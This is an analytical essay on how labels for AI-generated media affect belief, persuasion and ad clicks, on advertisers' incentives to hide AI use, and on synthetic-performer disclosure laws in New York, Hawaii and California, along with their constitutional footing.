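Labels make people doubt pictures of events that never happened. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed misleading AI-generated images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments, and every label they tested reduced belief in the claims. They collected the data in December 2023, when such images were still fairly new to most people.

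Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, ran a similar experiment in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures had a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants then said whether the event in each picture had really happened. Both labels reduced belief in the labelled pictures by just under 0.3 standard deviations, which would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 39th percentile.

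The two labels had almost the same effect, so viewers seem to have treated "AI-generated" as a warning that the content was false. That reaction helped them in this experiment because the labelled pictures were misleading, but it would mislead shoppers when an advertiser puts an AI-generated fashion model beside an accurate description of a coat.

Labels can make people doubt true claims. In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling an AI-generated picture in a political news post made people less likely to believe the post even when its claim was true. The research institute CISPA reports the same problem from a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU, in which labels reduced belief in false posts with AI pictures, but people also doubted true posts with labelled pictures.

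The Debrief describes an experiment in which more than 400 people read social media posts about science. The label made correct posts seem less credible and false ones more credible, which the researchers called a "truth-falsity crossover effect". This single, fairly small experiment shouldn't carry much weight until someone repeats it, but labels are a poor guide to whether a statement is true.

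Labels may also have no effect on how persuasive a message is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read arguments about public policies, and some saw a label saying that an AI model had written the text. The arguments moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The label made no significant difference to this effect, although more than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with 3,861 British adults, found that an AI label made a news article about a proposed policy seem less accurate but did not change support for the policy. This survey used a random sample of the population, whereas most of the other studies used volunteers from online panels.

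The findings on text may not apply to an advertisement in which a woman praises a cream. If they do, a viewer could know that she is computer-generated, trust the advertisement a little less and still conclude that the cream clears eczema.

Labels improve people's beliefs about how an advertisement was made, but there is no good evidence that they help people predict what the product will do. Experiments on advertisements have mostly measured clicks and attitudes, and almost none have tested such predictions. The closest evidence suggests that labels don't help. According to MediaCat, Patil and Rice (2026) combined data from Meta with experiments in a set of eight studies and found that an AI disclosure led people to assume that the product itself was of low quality. That inference is usually weak, since a company can make excellent soap and use cheap software to advertise it.

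### Advertisements without a label

If some synthetic pictures have labels, people may take the rest for real. Researchers first found a version of this effect with fact-checking. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed that putting warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate, which they called the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

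Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI labels. Seeing labels on some pictures raised belief in unlabelled pictures by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much as belief in labelled pictures fell. Most of the increase seems to have come from real photographs, which people were right to believe more. The increase for unlabelled AI pictures was smaller and could have been chance, but the experiment was too small to tell. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, and CISPA reports that people became more likely to trust unlabelled false posts.

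Labels can slightly raise belief in unlabelled pictures, and this effect matters more when labels are rare. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that a label lowered belief in the labelled picture by 0.091 and raised belief in each unlabelled picture by 0.019. If both figures hold for AI pictures generally, the harm cancels the benefit when there are about five unlabelled AI pictures for every labelled one, meaning roughly 17% are labelled. With the lower estimate of 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, the two effects cancel at about 11%. Science Feedback found visible labels on 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation, close to the 17% figure.

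This calculation is rough. The participants saw labels on a quarter of their posts, and people who rarely see labels may draw no conclusions from their absence. The participants were also young (average age 31), mostly well educated, and judging news rather than advertisements. Nobody has measured the effect in paid advertising.

Unlike fact-checking, advertising disclosure rules deliberately leave some synthetic content unlabelled. New York, for example, does not require a label on an advertisement with a celebrity's digital replica. A shopper who assumes an unlabelled advertisement contains no AI will often be wrong, even if every advertiser obeys the law.

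Mixed labelling can also spread suspicion. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an earlier experiment in which people read identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered trust only when they thought the set included both human and AI profiles. Advertising also mixes human and AI content. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) applies the same idea to Amazon, where readers can suspect any book because they can't check who wrote it.

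### What a fall in clicks means

Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose ran the best-known field test of labels in advertising, using banners for beauty products on Google's display network. *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, published by the software vendor Dataïads, reports results from 105,999 views and 4,026 clicks. Banners designed by human experts had a click-through rate of 3.73%, compared with 4.44% for those made entirely by AI. With a label disclosing the use of AI, the estimated rate was 2.56%.

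NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes this as a 31.5% decrease, the figure the IAB cites. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* explains that the comparison is with unlabelled human-made banners. A comparison with unlabelled AI-made banners would be more useful to an advertiser deciding whether to label one. Against their 4.44% rate, the fall is about 42%, though this is rough because the labelled estimate also covers banners that AI had only modified.

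Other studies also find a fall, but its size varies widely. Patil and Rice found that disclosure lowered the click-through rate by 2.23 percentage points. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024), in *Made with AI*, compared responses to TikTok posts before and after the platform made disclosure compulsory, also ran online experiments, and found that disclosure reduced engagement. In the MediaScience test, by contrast, viewers liked the advertisements with a text label at least as much as the unlabelled one. However, MediaScience worked with its own AI video platform, MediaPet, so it had an interest in finding that labels do no harm, and its groups were too small to rule out a modest fall in liking.

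*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results on how consumers respond to AI, from 76,142 people over two decades. The average response was mildly negative, at −0.21 standard deviations, but results varied so widely that the predicted range for a new study runs from −1.20 to +0.78. An advertiser can't assume that a label will affect a car commercial the way it affected the beauty banners.

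A fall in clicks could mean that consumers got information they wanted and acted on it, or that they rejected a good product because of how the company made the picture.

Considerable evidence supports the first reading. In the MediaScience survey, 60% of participants wanted a disclosure when AI simulates humans, but only 35% wanted one for backgrounds and 21% for colour and lighting. People who make that distinction are not simply hostile to AI. Patil and Rice found that the penalty was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement stressed the efficiency of machines. This makes sense because a potter who sells handmade mugs is partly selling care and effort, and a generated picture is some evidence against both. On TikTok, Carney and colleagues traced the loss of engagement to a weaker sense of connection with the creator, and ruled out general aversion to AI and doubts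 about quality. Followers who want a connection with a real person learn something relevant when they find out that a computer did part of the work.

In the beauty campaign, some of the AI-made banners also showed packaging that AI had designed. Shoppers had good reason to avoid those banners, since the bottle might not exist.

The second reading also has support. The Decoder reports that people rated identical images lower when they knew AI had made them. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. *Unspectacular Feed* notes that this happened whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. If the law forces everyone to disclose, disclosing is not evidence of a person's honesty, so a fall in trust can't be a judgement on character. People who assume a product is poor because its picture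 is synthetic are usually mistaken.

We can't tell from clicks which of the two readings is right, partly because clicks and purchases can move in opposite directions. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues ran an experiment with 152,634 users of a car-selling site in Asia. Some users saw a summary of customer reviews that listed a car's strengths and weaknesses. In groups of about 22,000 people, labelling this summary "AI-Generated" raised dealer appointments from 1,752 to 2,164 but reduced purchases from 70 to 38. When the summary listed only strengths, the label made almost no difference to purchases (87 against 85).

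The researchers think buyers trusted the AI to have read all the reviews, so they took both praise and criticism more seriously. If they are right, some of the 32 lost sales were of cars that people were better off not buying, although the site's owner would see only a loss. The experiment tested summaries of reviews rather than advertisements and involved few purchases, but it shows why clicks alone are not enough to judge a label.

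Labels seem more useful to consumers on synthetic people than on accurate product images. Most viewers say they want to know when a person in an ad is synthetic, and a viewer who turns away from an invented influencer has lost nothing. But a shopper who rejects a sofa because its accurate picture is labelled as AI-generated has probably made a worse choice. The evidence therefore supports the narrower labelling laws better than a notice on every ad that uses AI.

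### The reward for hiding AI

Whichever reading is right, disclosure costs the advertiser money. At the beauty campaign's click rates, a million views would bring about 44,400 clicks for an AI-made banner without a label, 37,300 for a human-made banner and 25,600 for a labelled AI-made one. If a click is worth 50 cents, leaving the label off the AI-made banner is worth $9,400. New York's penalty for a first violation is $1,000, so if one unlabelled advertisement in 20,000 led to a case, the expected penalty would be five cents per advertisement.

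*AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) found that undisclosed AI images in advertisements attracted higher click rates than human-made ones only when they did not look like AI. The study compared "sibling" advertisements on Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites. The same advertiser had launched these on the same day in the same campaign, some with AI images and some with human-made ones. Overall, the two kinds had similar click rates. People judged more than 45% of the AI images to be definitely or probably human-made.

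The data come from the summer of 2023, when Taboola's tool ran on Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator now several generations old. Today's generators make far more convincing pictures, so the share that passes as human-made is probably higher. Netzer presented the same finding from 4,633 sibling advertisements in *AI in Disguise* (February 2026). Advertisers therefore have a reason to avoid saturated colours and other signs of AI, and a visible label would undo that effort.

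Labels also give an honest advertiser a reason to avoid AI. If a labelled banner would bring 25,600 clicks and a human-made one 37,300, the difference is worth $5,850 at 50 cents a click, which could pay for a modest photo shoot. The beauty banner results therefore support SAG-AFTRA's hope that labels will protect actors' work, but the MediaScience video test does not.

Some brands already advertise that they don't use AI. According to Digiday's *The ad industry has an AI label problem*, the underwear brand Aerie promised in October 2025 not to use AI-generated bodies or people. It then cast Pamela Anderson in a commercial in which she asks a chatbot to create models who turn out to be real people. The baby products company Coterie has promised to use no AI-generated images in its social media marketing, which its chief executive called a way to win parents' trust. Such promises help shoppers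 if they are true. Pennycook and colleagues found that adding a "verified" mark to true headlines removed the implied truth effect, and a reliable "human-made" mark might do the same for advertisements. But a brand that breaks its promise has made a false claim, and outsiders will find such claims harder to check as generators improve.

Schilke and Reimann also found that people trusted someone even less when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the person admitted it. For a well-known brand, the risk of exposure by a photographer, a former employee or a detection company may matter more than a fine. A web shop that can change its name has little reputation to lose, so the sellers consumers most need to know about gain the most from hiding their use of AI.

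### An experiment that could settle the rest

Researchers do not yet know whether viewers understand which element of an advertisement a label refers to, whether labels help people make better purchases, how labels affect the way viewers respond to unlabelled advertisements, or whether people stop noticing the labels. One large experiment could test all four questions.

Researchers would choose ordinary products, such as stain removers and moisturisers, and have a laboratory measure how well each works. For each product they would make an accurate advertisement and an exaggerated one, each in two versions, one with a real actor and one with a matching generated performer. About 20,000 adults would then use a shopping app for eight weeks with a small budget and keep what they bought.

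The app would randomly assign each person to one of four groups. One group would see no labels. A second would see an icon on every advertisement with a generated performer, and a third would see the sentence "This performance features a synthetic performer" instead. The last group would see the sentence on only half of those advertisements. The groups need to be large because the effect on unlabelled pictures is small. If each participant rated one advertisement, detecting a difference of 0.057 standard deviations with the usual 80% chance of success would take about 4,800 people per group.

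After some of the advertisements, the app would ask participants what they noticed, which parts they thought a computer had made and how well they expected the product to work. Comparing their forecasts with the laboratory's measurements would show whether labels helped them recognize the exaggerated advertisements, and whether they made them doubt the accurate ones. Comparing the first week with the eighth would show whether the labels' effect faded.

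To interpret a fall in sales, the researchers would finish by giving everyone the laboratory results, telling them which performers were generated and letting them change their orders. If someone who had skipped a moisturiser because of the label still refused it after learning that it worked, the label would have served their preference about people in advertisements. If they now wanted it, the label would have misled them about the product.

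The researchers should publish how often each of these happened, because the average effect on sales would not show it. The experiment would be expensive, mostly because of the cost of the products. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that the EU isn't due to re-examine its labelling requirements until August 2028, which leaves enough time to run the experiment.

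## Do advertising labels spread to other fields?

Hawaii and California have drawn on New York's rule on synthetic performers, mainly because the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, pressed for it there too. There is much less evidence that labels have spread from advertising to other fields. Rules on house listings, fake doctors, election videos, news and music mostly respond to problems in those fields, and some are older than New York's law.

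### From New York to Hawaii and California

State Senator Michael Gianaris introduced the first version of New York's rule in May 2023, two months before Hollywood's actors went on strike, partly over AI. By June 2024 the bill, the New York State Senate's *Requires advertisements to disclose the use of a synthetic performer* (2023), already contained the core of the later law. It defined the performer as "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer", applied only to sellers with actual knowledge, and set penalties of $1,000 and $5,000. The 2025 bill added a requirement that the notice be conspicuous, along with exclusions for audio, translation and film trailers. Loeb & Loeb describe the exclusion of audio-only advertisements as a last-minute amendment.

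SAG-AFTRA counted the 2023 bill among those it was sponsoring or championing. The union described it as requiring disclosure whenever an advertisement uses synthetic media, but the bill's text is much narrower.

Hawaii's bill is the clearest case of copying. Legislators introduced it on 26 January 2026, less than seven weeks after Governor Hochul signed New York's law. The bill's second part, as the Hawaii Legislature printed it, repeated New York's definition, duty, exclusions and penalties almost word for word. SAG-AFTRA's Hawaii branch told legislators that the label "follows the lead of other states, like New York" (SAG-AFTRA (2026)).

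California's lawmakers borrowed less from New York. The California Senate Rules Committee's *False advertising* (2026) names the union SAG-AFTRA as the bill's source, or sponsor, which in California means the outside group that proposes a bill and campaigns for it. The February 2026 text had its own definition of a synthetic performer, but its exclusion for film and game advertising closely matched New York's. In April the bill's author, Senator Ashby, agreed to replace the definition with one that used New York's phrase about a performer "not recognizable as any identifiable natural" performer, and to add New York's exclusion for translation.

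The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *False advertising* (2026) doesn't mention New York and attributes the changes to stakeholders' concerns about the bill's scope. But New York's phrase is too unusual for its reappearance in California's bill to be a coincidence. The companies that opposed the bill may therefore have helped bring New York's wording to California, because it was narrower than the union's first draft.

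| | New York bill (June 2024) | New York law (2025) | Hawaii bill (January 2026) | California law (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performer not recognisable as a real person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Figures made without generative AI | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Seller must have actual knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audio advertisements | Covered | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |
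| Advertising for films and games | Covered | Mostly excluded | Mostly excluded | Mostly excluded |
| Penalty | $1,000, then $5,000 | $1,000, then $5,000 | $1,000, then $5,000 | Up to $2,500 per violation |

### How Hawaii lost the label

The Hawaii bill also contained rules on digital replicas of real people, and these caused most of the argument. In March 2026 SAG-AFTRA joined the Motion Picture Association and the recording industry's trade body in asking legislators to pause the bill. They preferred the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would give people a right over replicas of their own voice and likeness. Pausing the Hawaii bill would also have delayed the label, which was not among their objections, and the NO FAKES Act has no rule on invented performers. At the same hearing, Chaine (2026) backed the label as a protection against deceptive advertising, on behalf of the state's Commission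 on the Status of Women (*Testimony in SUPPORT of HB2137 HD2, Relating to Artificial Intelligence*).

TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association then told a Senate committee that the bill was too broad and vague. The Hawaii Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3355* (2026) records that only the Commission and one individual testified in support at that stage. The committee limited the labeling requirement to performers used deceptively, and on 29 April House and Senate negotiators removed it. They gave no reason, but the requirement was easy to remove because so few people had actively defended it.

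The film studios had more success with their own wording. In April the Motion Picture Association sent legislators a marked-up bill, which they received with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). The Hawaii Legislature's signed act includes the marked-up bill's definition of a replica, which resembles the one in the NO FAKES Act, and its exemption for documentaries and biographical works. The act leaves out the text that Hawaii had copied from New York.

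In all three states, legislators considered the performer label alongside a rule on consent. Hochul signed a law on replicas of dead performers on the same day as the label, and Ashby also wrote SB 1111, a California bill on unauthorised digital replicas. The consent rules passed in all three states, but the label passed in only two. Consent rules are easier to defend because they protect a person who can describe the harm at a hearing, whereas few viewers would come to complain about a synthetic model.

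### House listings

California's Assembly Bill 723, signed in October 2025 and effective from 1 January 2026, requires estate agents who advertise property for sale with a digitally altered picture to say so on or beside the image. They must also provide a link or QR code to the original. The rule covers changes such as added furniture, new flooring or a better view from the window, but not ordinary corrections to lighting, colour or cropping.

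Newsom signed this bill two months before Hochul signed New York's synthetic performer bill, so it did not follow an enacted law on synthetic performers. New York's bill had been public since 2023, but the two texts share little beyond requiring a notice. The property rule depends on what was changed in the picture of the house, regardless of whether the editor used AI or older software. An invented family sitting on a real sofa falls under the performer laws instead.

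Linking an altered property photo to the original is a better remedy for a misleading picture than the words "AI-generated", because buyers can compare the two images and see what the agent changed. A fashion brand could similarly link a generated picture to a photograph of the dress on a real person.

### AI-made doctors

Senator Lena Gonzalez introduced SB 1146, a health advertising bill sponsored by the California Medical Association, on 18 February 2026, six days after Ashby introduced SB 1050. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Advertisement claims* (2026) gives fake doctors as the reason for the bill. In one example, somebody had cloned Robert Lustig, an endocrinologist, to sell "liquid pearls" for weight loss on Facebook. Gonzalez also cited an investigation that found more than 100 videos with AI-made doctors in one month.

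The bill covered invented doctors as well as replicas of real ones, and it would have let a real doctor sue over a missing notice on their replica. Lawmakers aligned it with SB 1050 in June, and wording from each bill seems to have been added to the other. The health bill required a "realistic impression" of a human performer before SB 1050 did, and the signed version of SB 1050 includes the word "realistic".

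Both bills responded to existing problems, since the press had reported on fake doctors in 2025, before New York had a law. But the health bill's definition of an invented performer is clearly related to New York's, so New York's wording did reach the health field, though only in a bill.

SB 1146 passed the state Senate 36 to 0 and had no registered opponents in June. LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026) shows that the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it on 13 August, which stopped it for the session. On the same day, the committee approved SB 1050 by 12 to 1, although much of the advertising and technology industries opposed it. The voting record does not include reasons for the different results. SB 1050 already covered invented doctors, which may have made a separate bill seem less urgent.

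From January 2027, the general advertising rule will cover an invented doctor but not a clone of Lustig, because he is recognisable. His best protection is consent law, which SB 1111 explicitly extended to digital replicas.

### Elections came first

Texas and California passed laws against deceptive deepfakes of election candidates in 2019, four years before Gianaris wrote his bill. Hawaii followed in 2024 with Act 191. During election season, the act prohibited people from recklessly distributing deceptive media that could damage a candidate, unless it carried a prominent disclaimer. Recording Law's *Hawaii AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026) counts 28 other states with laws on election deepfakes.

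Google also started with election advertisers, requiring them to disclose synthetic content from November 2023, more than two years before it added its labelling setting for commercial advertisers.

Any influence between the two fields probably ran from politics to commerce. The "false news narrative" that New York's legislators cited as a reason for their advertising bill sounds like a worry about elections. No text in the record shows legislators borrowing from a commercial law to write an election law.

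### News, music and film

Journalists developed their own principles. In November 2023, Reporters Without Borders and its partners published the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which asks news organisations to disclose any use of AI that significantly affects their work. Its argument is based on trust in journalism and does not depend on advertising law. In the EU, one paragraph of the AI Act covers both deepfakes in advertisements and certain AI-written text on matters of public interest, so neither rule came from the other.

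In September 2025 the music service Spotify said it would support an industry standard for crediting AI. The credits can show whether AI made the vocals or instruments or did the post-production, which makes them more informative than most advertising labels. Spotify acted before New York's law was signed, and the music industry already had a system of credits to extend.

In film and television, SAG-AFTRA's 2026 agreement with the studios limits the use of synthetic performers but does not require studios to tell viewers about them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *False advertising* (2026), the agreement bars synthetic performers unless they bring "significant additional value" to a production. A studio must notify the union and bargain before using one, and the union can take the dispute to arbitration if they do not agree.

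This protects actors' work more directly than a label does, because the union has a say before the performer appears. The committee also describes the reaction to Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whom a talent agency signed in 2025. The union complained that her makers had trained the software on actors' performances without permission or payment, which a notice on her films would not address.

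The advertising laws also exempt trailers, which limits their reach into entertainment. A legislator who wanted labels on films would have to write a new law and defend it against stronger constitutional objections.

### What American courts allow

American courts usually allow a state to make advertisers disclose plain facts. The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that information. The Court reasoned that advertisers have little constitutional interest in withholding facts, so a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and does not unduly burden the advertiser.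 A state must meet a stricter test to ban truthful advertising.

Whether a human performed in an advertisement is normally a question of fact. California's legislature declared, in the text that GovBuddy reproduces, that its label is "a purely factual commercial disclosure". Courts will decide that for themselves, but the drafters were plainly preparing a *Zauderer* defence. The Reason Foundation notes that SB 1050 treats a missing label as a kind of omission under existing false advertising law, which ties the duty more closely to deception.

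The legality of a disclosure rule is hardest to settle when the advertisement deceives nobody about the product, such as one showing a silent synthetic model with a bottle. A challenger in New York could cite a 1996 decision by the federal appeals court that covers the state. That court sided with dairy producers against Vermont's required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone, because the state relied mainly on consumers' wish to know. New York could cite a 2014 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which upheld country-of-origin labels on meat and accepted reasons other than preventing deception. The outcome could therefore depend on which court hears the case.

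The state would also need evidence of a real problem. In 2018 the Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centres that objected to notices California required, partly because the state had shown only a hypothetical harm. The MediaScience experiment would help a state show a real one, since most people who saw its unlabelled advertisement did not realise that AI had made it. It would be weaker evidence that the mistake matters to viewers.

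A challenger would probably argue that the label is really meant to protect actors from competition. In their letter asking Hochul to sign the New York bill, Damon and Bennett (2025), two SAG-AFTRA officials, cited fraud and consumers' need to know who is real, and did not mention jobs. Ashby was less careful in her statement for SB 1050, which listed the threat to California's "entertainment workforce" alongside the deception of consumers. Courts can uphold a law that has several aims, but the state would do better to defend the label as information for buyers.

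Political speech has much stronger protection than commercial advertising. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked Hawaii's Act 191 after the Babylon Bee, a satirical publication, sued. According to Recording Law, Park found that the act discriminated by content and speaker, and that its ban on sharing media in "reckless disregard" of the harm to a candidate was too vague. Park also found that Hawaii had not shown that existing defamation law, education and counter-speech would not be enough, and objected that a compulsory disclaimer on a parody "would kill the joke". In August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled against two California laws on election deepfakes, one on free speech grounds and the other because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects online services.

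These rulings do not suggest that courts will strike down the synthetic performer laws, which apply to commercial speech and let an advertiser publish the advertisement as long as it adds a factual disclosure. In April 2026, after the state had lost the Babylon Bee case, the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General drew the same distinction, telling legislators that commercial speech has First Amendment protection but is "still subject to permissible disclosure requirements".

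Parts of the laws are still open to challenge, including New York's failure to define "conspicuously" and its lack of an exception for generated passers-by. A challenger with a comic advertisement could also make some use of the argument that labels spoil jokes. A court is therefore more likely to refuse to apply New York's law to a trivial case than to strike down the whole law. California's law is easier to defend because it uses a "prominently" test and sets no minimum size for the label. In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked a San Francisco rule that required a health warning to fill 20% of an advertisement for sugary drinks.

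### California's general law went the other way

California was adding a visible notice to advertisements while moving its general law on AI-made content towards marks that people can't see. The California AI Transparency Act originally required the makers of large generative AI systems to include a hidden mark and offer users the option of a visible one. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that Newsom signed SB 1000, which focuses the act on embedded disclosures rather than visible ones. The bill also removes the threshold of a million monthly users, so the act now covers smaller publicly accessible systems. The changes took effect on signing.

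The two laws are compatible. A company that makes an image generator cannot know whether a picture will end up in a private joke or a skincare advertisement, but the advertiser knows how it will use the picture. The EU divides the duties in the same way. But SB 1000 is evidence against the idea that advertising labels will lead to visible labels on everything, because the same legislature, in the same session, required a visible notice only for a narrow class of advertisements and relied on software for the rest.

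### How the labels travel

The evidence suggests that the rules spread between states mainly through copied text and lobbying by the union SAG-AFTRA. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Laws Requiring Advertising Disclosures and NIL Consent* predicted that other states would use New York's law as a model, and Hawaii's legislators did so almost immediately. But a copied bill still needs supporters through every committee. SAG-AFTRA sponsored the California bill and supported it until it passed, whereas in Hawaii it also opposed the same bill's rules on replicas. Three states are too few to prove that this explains the different outcomes.

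Sponsorship by a trade or professional body has had mixed results outside performers' work. A bill sponsored by doctors did not pass California's Assembly, even though it had no registered opponents, while the studios got their own definition into Hawaii's law.

Platform policies have spread labels across borders to some extent. TikTok's rule applies even where no law requires a label, although Google varies its visible notice by region. Neither policy is evidence that a commercial rule has spread to another field.

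Whether companies apply the strictest rule everywhere is less clear. One label for all states would save an agency from making separate versions, and Kelley Drye's mistaken report on Hawaii may have led some brands to label advertisements there when they had no duty to. But 4A's, the advertising agencies' trade association, warned in *New York Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill Draws Industry Opposition Over Broad Scope* that agencies would have to produce versions specifically for New York. Nobody seems to have checked which happened. A researcher could find out by comparing the notices on the same national campaigns in New York and in a state without a labelling law.
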